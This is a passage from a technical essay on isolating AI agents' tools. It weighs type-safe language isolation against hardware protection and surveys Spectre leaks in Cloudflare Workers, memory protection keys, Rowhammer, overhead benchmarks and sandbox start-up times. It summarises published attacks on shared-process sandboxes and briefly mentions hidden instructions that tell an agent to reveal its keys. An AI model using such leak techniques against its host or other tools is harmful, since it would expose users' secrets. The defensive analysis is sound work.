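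Speculation lets a program use this to read memory that it could never reach legally. Mcilroy and colleagues concluded that, in most languages with a timer and on most processors of the time, someone could write a well-typed procedure that returns any chosen bit of its process's memory. They built such procedures for JavaScript and WebAssembly. The vulnerable features include array-bounds tests, type tests, calls to methods chosen at run time and the main loop of an interpreter. Running a model's script in an interpreter written in a safe language therefore doesn't remove the problem, although exploiting an interpreter generally takes more knowledge of the processor than exploiting a bounds test.

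They also tested defences that the compiler could add to V8's output, and measured the slowdown on the Octane JavaScript benchmark unless another benchmark is listed in the table.

| Defence | Effect | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| A barrier at every branch | Holds back later reads until the processor has settled the branch | 2.8 times |
| Masked array indexes | Turns an out-of-range index into a harmless one, even during speculation | 10% |
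| Masked reads after any safety test | Redirects reads that follow a wrong prediction | 19% |
| Masked WebAssembly addresses | Keeps speculative reads inside linear memory | 10–20% for WebAssembly |

None of these defences covered every variant. In one, the processor reads a location before an earlier write to it has taken effect, so the program briefly works with an old value. Mcilroy and colleagues write that this variant "defeats everything we could think of". The masks were also fragile. They do nothing during normal execution, and an optimization one engineer added to V8's compiler unintentionally removed some of them. Making clocks less precise slowed attacks without stopping them, because a program can enlarge a small timing difference until a coarse clock can measure it.

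Mcilroy and colleagues concluded that speculative execution defeats "all language-enforced confidentiality" within one address space. Chrome moved to site isolation, which puts code from different websites into different processes. Mcilroy and colleagues also mention "serious efforts" to build operating systems whose processes share an address space and rely only on a memory-safe language for isolation. Singularity usually ran this way, and in that configuration the kernel's memory would be exposed as well. The experiments by Mcilroy and colleagues covered only leaks within a process, so they don't measure how much protection separate processes provide.

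An installer like Singularity's could also check programs for speculative leaks, but the check would be incomplete. *Detecting speculative leaks with compositional semantics* (2026) explains that a sound analysis has to include every way a processor speculates, because some leaks arise only when two mechanisms interact. It adds that nobody outside the manufacturers has a precise list of these mechanisms for current processors, and that attacks keep revealing new ones. A program that passed the check at installation could therefore turn out to be unsafe later, even if nobody had changed it.

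### Cloudflare Workers

Cloudflare kept the design that Google abandoned. Its Workers service runs each customer's JavaScript or WebAssembly in a V8 isolate, which has its own heap but shares a process, and therefore an address space, with other customers' programs. This avoids the overhead of a separate process for each customer. In 2021 a process could hold programs from up to 2,000 customers, and Schwarzl and Pedersen now put the figure in the tens of thousands.

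Cloudflare accepts in its security documentation that it cannot rule out every leak through speculative execution, and it aims to make attacks too slow to be useful. A Worker's clock shows the time of the last input or output and doesn't advance while the program computes. Workers cannot use threads or shared memory, which a program could use to build its own clock. Cloudflare also separates customers into processes by how much it trusts them, so a free account never shares a process with a large business. It can also restart the whole runtime daily, so that an attacker has to start searching memory for secrets again.

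Schwarzl and colleagues showed in 2021 that these restrictions were not enough. Their test program leaked 120 bits an hour using a clock on another server. Cloudflare stressed that this was an ideal case, because the server meant to be remote was on the same machine.

The same study introduced Dynamic Process Isolation, which monitors the processor's performance counters for signs of an attack and moves suspicious programs into separate processes. This added about 2% overhead and wrongly flagged 0.61% of programs. A false alarm does little harm because the program keeps running with somewhat more overhead.

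*Remote-Timer-as-a-Service* (Schwarzl, Xiao and colleagues, August 2026) reports a much faster attack on the production service with all of these defences switched on. Working with Cloudflare, the researchers attacked only Workers they controlled and recovered a login token they had placed in one of them. Their method leaked up to 12 bits a second with 99.16% accuracy.

Reading a 256-bit encryption key takes about 2 hours and 8 minutes at 120 bits an hour, but only about 21 seconds at 12 bits a second. At 99.16% accuracy, about two of the 256 bits would be wrong on average, so an attacker would probably have to read the key more than once. The attacker would also have to find it in memory first. The researchers measured their rates at night on lightly loaded machines, again with the clock on the same machine, but found that slower attacks remained feasible under heavy load.

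The frozen clock didn't prevent the attack because a Worker could still ask another server for the time. Schwarzl and colleagues see no way to prevent this if a program may connect to servers of its choice. Dynamic Process Isolation moved a suspicious program only after the program had finished, and some Workers can run for many hours. Heavy network traffic also made an attack look more like ordinary work. Cloudflare wrote in its documentation that it had been unable to develop a remote timing attack that works in production, but the 2026 result has made that statement out of date. Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had exploited the vulnerability in the previous three years.

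An agent's developer can restrict tools more tightly than Cloudflare can restrict its paying customers' code. The spreadsheet plugin needs no network connection, so the developer can deny it one, which keeps it from reading an outside clock. The WebAssembly runtime doesn't have to give it a local clock either. An attack would then be much harder, though anyone who could see how quickly the plugin answered could still time it roughly. A plugin that fetches exchange rates needs a connection, but restricting it to one trusted host would at least keep it from reaching a clock that the attacker runs.

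### Memory protection keys

Cloudflare had already put its response into production when the study appeared. Its monitoring no longer waits for a long-running program to finish. It also adopted V8's heap sandbox, which replaces the full memory address the attack relied on with an offset. The attack then stopped working in the researchers' test, but they warn that V8 has not yet converted all its objects and that other variants of Spectre may still work.

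The third change brought back hardware memory protection in a lighter form. Corry and Gupta explain in *Safe in the sandbox* that an ordinary page table gives every thread in a process the same access to memory. With memory protection keys, each page also carries a small number, its key, and the processor records which keys the running thread may use. The processor blocks a thread from accessing any page whose key it lacks, even within the same process. Since September 2025, Cloudflare has used these keys to protect each isolate's heap from other isolates.

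The main limitation of memory protection keys is their number. Modern x86 processors provide up to 15, and V8 needs a few of them, which leaves about 12. If each isolate gets one of these at random, an attempt to read another isolate's heap will find it protected by a different key about 11 times out of 12. In a process with 2,000 isolates, about 167 would share each key.

Cloudflare improves on this by assigning keys in strict rotation, so that no two sandboxes within 32 gibibytes of each other share a key. A corrupted array index can reach no further than that from inside a sandbox, so Corry and Gupta expect the keys to catch every such access. The guarantee doesn't cover a flaw that lets a program read any address it chooses in the process.

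An agent running fewer than a dozen tools at once could avoid the shortage by giving each tool its own key. But the keys still rely on the language to keep tools from running arbitrary machine code. Corry and Gupta assume that an attacker cannot run such code, because it could change which keys its thread may use. A native library inside the spreadsheet plugin could therefore defeat the protection, though it could not rewrite a page table from an ordinary process.

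Schwarzl and colleagues conclude that hardware-assisted protection is the most effective defence against Spectre in a shared process, and that Cloudflare's software-only measures were not enough. Schwarzl and Pedersen add that the keys reduce the leaks but do not stop them. Cloudflare's experience is strong evidence against relying on the language alone, because the company controlled the compiler, the clocks and the whole runtime, worked on the problem for years, and still had to add a hardware barrier.

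### Leaks between separate address spaces

Separate address spaces don't eliminate speculative leaks either. Meltdown, disclosed alongside Spectre, let ordinary programs on Intel processors speculatively read kernel memory that the hardware was supposed to protect. Operating systems fixed it by changing how they map kernel memory.

A more recent attack targeted virtual machines, which normally provide stronger separation than processes. VMScape, published by researchers at ETH Zurich in September 2025, lets a program inside a virtual machine read memory from the software that runs that machine on the host. SecurityWeek reports a rate of 32 bytes (256 bits) a second on AMD's Zen 4 processors, over 20 times the rate in the Cloudflare study. The researchers found and extracted a disk-encryption key in about 18 minutes. The attack worked because the processor did not fully separate the virtual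 machine's prediction records from the host's.

VMScape shows that hardware boundaries can also fail badly, but they are easier to repair. When a processor switches between processes or virtual machines, trusted software takes control and can clear or restrict the state they share. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing protections can mitigate the problem on Intel processors and that Intel engineers were working with Linux developers to apply them. Two plugins in one process can pass control to each other without such a switch. Schwarzl and colleagues noted in 2021 that processor updates can stop one process from influencing another's predictions, but that they don't stop a program from causing wrong predictions inside its own process.

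### Secrets within reach of a tool

Speculative leaks threaten the confidentiality of memory but not its integrity, because the processor discards speculative writes along with the other results. Type safety therefore still prevents the spreadsheet plugin from altering the agent's instructions or another tool's data. However, if the plugin can read a password, an attacker can use it to log in elsewhere and change things there.

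How much a plugin could learn depends on what else is in its address space. If the plugin runs inside the agent's process, the conversation, the user's files and the agent's access keys may all be in memory. If it runs in a separate process that holds only one spreadsheet and no passwords, a speculative read would reveal little that the plugin isn't already allowed to read. Wassette falls between these cases because it runs separately from the agent, but its tools share a process. A malicious tool might therefore be able to read a password that the user had granted to another tool.

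Cloudflare now offers its isolates for running code that AI agents write. In *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster*, Varda, Pai and Gupta describe a service that starts a new isolate for each snippet in a few milliseconds, usually on the same machine as the Worker that requested it and sometimes on the same thread. They recommend that developers keep access keys out of the generated code, arguing that an agent cannot leak a key it never knows. Instead, the developer's own code intercepts each request that the generated code sends to an outside service and adds the key.

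This works against a hidden instruction for the agent to reveal its keys. It is weaker against a speculative leak, because the code that adds the key has to hold it in memory. If that code runs in the same process as the snippet, the key is in the shared address space, and its safety depends on memory protection keys and Cloudflare's other defences.

LeakLess, a research design that Schwarzl and colleagues discuss, moves secrets into a separate process or onto another machine, which inserts them into outgoing requests. A speculative read inside the snippet's process then can't expose stored keys, because they aren't in its memory. But developers have to mark which data is secret, and the method doesn't suit data that the code must process directly. The spreadsheet plugin can leave the user's password in another process, for example, but it needs the spreadsheet's contents in its own memory.

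### Memory errors that break type safety

A hardware fault can also let a type-safe program escape its isolation. Govindavajhala and Appel (2003), in *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine*, point out that every proof of type safety assumes that the computer executes instructions correctly. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory, a program may read back a different value from the one it stored. If that value is a reference, it may now point to an object of another type, and the program can then treat a number as a pointer, which the verifier had ruled out.

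A single-bit memory error rarely causes a security breach in an ordinary program. An earlier study had estimated that an error in the code of the login program `ssh` would compromise security about 0.1% of the time. Govindavajhala and Appel wrote a Java program that passed the bytecode verifier and arranged its data so that most errors would be exploitable. About 70% of single-bit errors in the program's data space let it take over IBM's Java virtual machine.

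Govindavajhala and Appel also flipped random bits anywhere in the computer's memory, including parts that the program didn't use. The program took control in 998 of 3,032 trials on IBM's virtual machine and in 112 of 292 on Sun's. They also caused real errors by heating the memory chips to 100°C. They say the technique applies to proof-carrying code too, so checking the compiled machine code, as Verve does, would not prevent it, because the error happens after the code has been checked.

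Aiken and colleagues knew of this result when they described Singularity's processes. They replied that "the same concern applies when using hardware protection", and recommended more use of error-correcting codes on memory and data paths. These codes add bits that let the hardware detect and often repair errors.

Their reply is correct, and later work on Rowhammer supports it. In Rowhammer, repeated access to one row of memory cells drains charge from neighbouring rows and can flip their bits, so an attacker no longer has to wait for a cosmic ray. The flipped bits can be in a page table, and *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) notes that such changes can give a program higher privileges, in which case hardware isolation fails too. The problem has become worse as manufacturers have packed memory cells more tightly.

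But language-based isolation alone is more exposed to memory errors than hardware isolation. A single flipped bit in the plugin's own data can be enough to break it, and a hostile plugin can make a useful flip more likely by filling a large amount of memory with suitable references. If the plugin runs in a separate address space, the same error may break type safety inside the plugin, but the page table still confines the plugin. To escape, the attacker needs an error in the page table or in other sensitive data outside the plugin.

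Error-correcting memory reduces the danger in both cases. It usually corrects one wrong bit in each word and detects two. An attacker can get past it with a carefully chosen group of errors, but searching for such a group causes errors that the system can detect and log. *Thunderhammer* (2025), a study of Rowhammer through devices connected to a computer's external ports, concludes that error correction cannot fully stop Rowhammer but could greatly reduce it. DDR5, the current generation of memory for PCs and servers, also refreshes its cells every 32 milliseconds instead of every 64, which gives them less time to lose charge. Many laptops lack full error correction, so a coding agent on a developer's machine may have less protection against these faults than one in a data centre.

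## What hardware protection costs and what it adds

A hardware barrier around tool code limits the damage from compiler bugs, unchecked C libraries and leaks through speculative execution. Singularity's designers left it out to keep process overhead low, but they built it as an option, which let them measure the overhead it adds by running the same programs on the same machine with and without it.

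### Six versions of one system

Protection domains provide optional hardware protection, and an administrator decides which software-isolated processes (SIPs) share one. A domain that runs at kernel level shares the kernel's exchange heap, so its processes can send a message by passing a pointer. A domain at user level has its own exchange heap, so the kernel must copy each message twice, first into its own heap and then into the receiver's. For blocks of a page or more, the kernel can change the page tables instead of copying them.

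Aiken and colleagues combined page tables, separate address spaces and privilege levels in six configurations:

| Configuration | Page tables | Address spaces | Applications run at |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIP-Phys | Off | One for everything | Kernel level |
| SIP-Page | On | One for everything | Kernel level |
| HIP-R0 | On | One for the application, one for the rest | Kernel level |
| HIP-R0-S | On | One for each process | Kernel level |
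| HIP-R3 | On | One for the application, one for the rest | User level |
| HIP-R3-S | On | One for each process | User level |

SIP-Phys relies on software isolation alone. HIP-R3 resembles Linux or Windows, where the kernel, drivers and file system share one protected space. HIP-R3-S resembles a microkernel, which runs its drivers and file system as separate unprivileged processes. The programs were type-safe SIPs in all six configurations, so the measurements show the overhead of adding hardware protection to language-based isolation, not of replacing one with the other.

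### What each layer cost

One test program read 50,000 files. Each read involved the application, the file system and the disk driver, which ran as separate processes and exchanged messages. Turning on page tables made this program 6.3% slower than SIP-Phys. Giving the application its own address space raised the slowdown to 18.9%, and moving it to user level raised it to 33.0%. With every process in its own user-level domain, the program was 37.7% slower.

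Part of the slowdown came from the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small processor cache that holds recently used page-table entries. When an entry is missing, the processor reads the page table from memory. The test machine discarded most of these entries whenever it switched address spaces. Giving the application a separate address space therefore made cache misses from refilling the TLB almost six times as frequent in the file test, even though it added no instructions.

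The other test compiled Singularity's kernel, about 165,000 lines of code, in about 40 seconds. Every configuration with page tables slowed compilation by about 2.5%, regardless of the number of domains, because nearly all the work took place in one process.

When Aiken and colleagues also removed the run-time safety checks, such as those on array bounds and casts, the compiler used 4.5% fewer cycles and the file test 4.7% fewer. The checks therefore added slightly more overhead than hardware protection did for the compiler, but far less for the file test. They also catch errors inside a program that a page table would miss.

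The table gives the cost of three basic operations in processor cycles. The Singularity columns are SIP-Phys and HIP-R3.

| Operation | Software isolation | Hardware isolation | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel call | 80 | 304 | 437 | 627 |
| One-byte message to another process and back | 1,041 | 2,580 | 5,797 | 6,344 |
| Creating a process | 388,162 | 830,999 | 719,447 | 5,375,735 |

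At the test machine's 1.8 GHz, creating a process took about 0.22 milliseconds with software isolation and 0.46 milliseconds with hardware isolation.

The message figure for hardware isolation is lower than it would be for an isolated plugin, because the two processes in that test shared a domain. A one-byte message between user-level domains took roughly 10,000 cycles, about ten times as many as under software isolation. For a 32-kilobyte message, the ratio was about 25, because the kernel had to copy the data.

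### A quarter of a millisecond in an agent's turn

An agent that started each tool in a software-isolated process would save about 0.25 milliseconds per start on a machine from 2006. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4,300 recorded sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. The average step had 1.2 tool calls, and in the median step the model took 4.9 seconds to generate its output, about 20,000 times as long as the saving from one start. That saving would reach 1% of the generation time only if the model responded in about 25 milliseconds.

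The software around the tool call also takes much longer than creating a process. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues measured the time from the model's request to the tool's result and subtracted the time the tool itself ran. The median difference was 0.13 seconds, about 500 times what software isolation would save. This difference can include permission checks, scheduling and starting a shell.

Some tools are quick enough that the saving is a noticeable part of their running time. *AgentLens* (2026) reports a median of 2.9 milliseconds for calls to the text-search program `grep`, compared with 40.7 milliseconds for Python. Saving a quarter of a millisecond per `grep` call is worthwhile if a program makes thousands of them, but the user of an ordinary agent is mostly waiting for the model. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) found that the model accounted for 71–98% of the running time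 in the workloads it covers.

The overhead of hardware isolation matters more when one program calls another many times without returning to the model. Suppose a model-written program passes a million spreadsheet rows to the plugin, one message per row, and the two run in separate user-level domains. On Singularity's test machine, the domain boundary would add around 9,000 cycles per message, or five seconds in total, as long as a typical model call. Sending a thousand rows at a time would reduce that to roughly 15 milliseconds, assuming about 32 bytes per row. Developers can often reduce the overhead this way without removing the barrier.

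A company that hosts tools for thousands of customers has to consider memory as well as speed. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) reports that an idle Docker container uses about 50 megabytes, and that 512 containers running at once used only 5% of a large server's memory. At that rate, 10,000 idle containers would need 500 gigabytes. Page tables probably account for little of this, since each container also runs its own software.

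*Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) monitored more than 100 sandboxes and found them idle most of the time, with sharp peaks in processor use during tool calls. A provider can save an idle sandbox to disk and restore it for the next call, but agents call tools so often that the repeated saving and restoring adds its own overhead. Cloudflare avoids much of this overhead with its shared processes, to which it has now added memory protection keys.

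### Newer hardware and newer languages

The overhead of both kinds of isolation has fallen since 2006. Li, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Overheads of Hardware and Language-Based IPC Mechanisms*, asked whether a safe language would still have an advantage if hardware could switch between protected components with no overhead. They wrote an optimized call between components, with an instruction that does nothing in place of the hardware switch.

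The call still took 111–164 cycles. A component cannot rely on the code it calls to preserve its registers or leave its stack alone, so it has to save and clear its registers and find a separate stack for the other component. Saving the extended registers, which processors use for operations on several numbers at once, raised the total to as much as 406 cycles. In Rust, the compiler ensures that the called code preserves the caller's registers and does not corrupt its stack, and a call took 1–7 cycles. A call took 16–18 cycles in a system that could also recover when the called component crashed. A well-optimized call between ordinary address spaces took 814 cycles.

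Li and colleagues then built the same chain of network functions in Rust and C++. Rust was 4–8% slower, mostly because of its higher-level data types. When the chain handled one packet at a time, hardware isolation cut the C++ version to 54% of its unprotected speed, even with the switch itself taking no time. With larger batches, the isolated C++ version caught up with Rust and at best ran 5% faster. The researchers had switched off Linux's protections against speculative attacks, reasoning that newer processors were fixing such problems in hardware. With those protections on, crossing a hardware boundary could take longer.

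Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations and Opportunities of Modern Hardware Isolation Mechanisms*, measured the overhead of commercially available mechanisms. Memory protection keys, combined with an Intel feature that restricts where a program can jump, slowed standard processor benchmarks by an average of 0.4%. Software fault isolation slowed them by 17.4%. On a phone with an ARM processor, isolation based on memory tags added 20% overhead, and isolation based on cryptographically signed pointers added over 100%. The three slower methods have to add instructions to the program's memory accesses.

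Changing the active keys takes about 40 cycles on the Intel machine that Chen and colleagues used, plus the time to save registers and switch stacks. They report 771 cycles for an optimized call that uses page tables. The shortage of keys is worse in their design because each buffer passed between components without copying also needs a key. Changing keys affects only the processor core that makes the change, so a program that uses several cores on one buffer may still have to copy the data.

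The overheads of 0.4% for protection keys and 4–8% for Rust come from different benchmarks, so they can't be compared directly. But they suggest that hardware protection is no longer the slower option for a tool that computes for a while and returns one answer. The safe language is still clearly faster when components call each other constantly.

### Starting a sandbox

Most agents that isolate their tools start more than a bare process. Wang and Zheng list approximate start-up times for several kinds of sandbox:

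| Sandbox | Start-up time |
|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms |
| Firejail or Bubblewrap (restricted Linux processes) | 30 ms |
| Firecracker (small virtual machine) | 100 ms |
| gVisor (intermediate kernel) | 200 ms |
| Docker without administrator rights | 300 ms |

Setting up restrictions takes about 5 of Sandlock's 6 milliseconds of startup time. Sandlock's processes also have hardware-protected memory, so memory protection cannot account for Docker's 300 milliseconds. Wang and Zheng attribute Docker's delay to preparing its file-system image and its restricted view of the machine. At thirty commands a minute, startup would take nine seconds of each minute with Docker and about a fifth of a second with Sandlock.

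Sandlock can also load a program once and then create confined copies that share its memory until one of them modifies it. Creating each copy takes about 0.53 milliseconds, close to the time Singularity took to create a hardware-isolated process.

Start-up can still take much of a task's time. *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time in its coding tasks. *SpecBox* (2026) proposes to hide this delay by predicting which sandbox the agent will need and starting it while the model is still generating text.

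Loading libraries often takes longer than creating the sandbox. In *Readie*, Sivaraman, Li and colleagues (2026) found that importing a common Python package (pandas, PyTorch or NLTK) from disk took 1.0–2.8 seconds, even when Python had already compiled it to bytecode. Restoring a saved gVisor sandbox with the package already in memory took 0.29–0.42 seconds. A software-isolated process would also have to load its libraries, so removing hardware protection would not remove this delay.

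Firecracker is a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine that isolates code more strongly than a container does. Prasakis notes that Amazon uses it to run its cloud customers' code. His own microVM sandbox, SideKernel, starts only one virtual machine per coding-agent session, so a start-up time like Firecracker's would hardly matter. Wang and Zheng's sandbox starts much faster, but they still recommend a microVM for hostile code from many customers.

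Sandbox users complain more about inconvenience than speed. Of the 33 current and former sandbox users in Prasakis's informal survey, 4 said a sandbox was slow or slowed their machine. Eight had trouble with networking, 8 disliked having to set up their tools again, and 7 found it hard or slow to share files with the host. Language-based isolation would not obviously help with these problems, because a plugin confined by type safety also needs someone to grant it access to files and the network.

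### The dispute over using both layers

Aiken and colleagues, who designed Singularity, valued hardware protection as a second defence against errors in trusted code that nobody had yet verified, such as the garbage collector. They wanted administrators to use it where the risk justified the overhead. For example, an application could have its own hardware protection domain while the drivers stayed in the kernel's. They expected hardware isolation to become less necessary as verification improved. Verve supports that expectation for a small system, but better proofs of type safety would not stop Spectre attacks.

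Gernot Heiser, a leading developer of the L4 family of microkernels, objected that array checks and garbage collection slow a language-safe system all the time, while hardware protection slows a system mainly when programs call the kernel or each other. He treated the 4.7% that Singularity gained without its checks as a minimum estimate of the slowdown from language safety, since the garbage collector was probably still running in that test. He also complained that the team had compared Singularity with Windows, Linux and FreeBSD but not with a fast microkernel. By his figures, L4 sent a short message between hardware-protected processes in 230 cycles, while Singularity took 803 on a similar machine.

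This is a strong objection to the claim that Singularity's messages were fast because they avoided hardware protection, since L4 used hardware protection and its messages were faster. However, a safe language can do better than Singularity's message system, as the 16–18 cycles in the Rust study show, and Rust needs no garbage collector. Many agent tools are also already written in Python or JavaScript. Their developers have accepted the drawbacks of a safe language for other reasons, so using it for isolation as well adds little overhead.

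Eddie Kohler, a computer scientist at Harvard, saw no reason except speed to leave out the hardware barrier, although the project's goal was dependability. He also doubted that the 37.7% slowdown applied more widely, because Singularity's messages were designed for a shared address space. He thought a conventional C server would probably gain less from moving into the kernel's address space.

The best reply to Kohler is that developers often don't use isolation with high overhead, as when they loaded plug-ins and drivers directly into their host programs. If software isolation has low enough overhead to put around every plug-in, the system may be more dependable than one with a few well-protected processes full of unprotected extensions. This reply is much weaker for an agent that makes one or two tool calls between model responses, because the agent can give every tool its own address space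 without the user noticing the delay.

Kohler also wished that the team had tried different safety rules for different kinds of isolation. A program's manifest could state how much isolation it needs. A process in its own address space could load code at runtime or use an unsafe language, and the kernel would check or copy its messages. The spreadsheet plugin could then keep its C decompression library.
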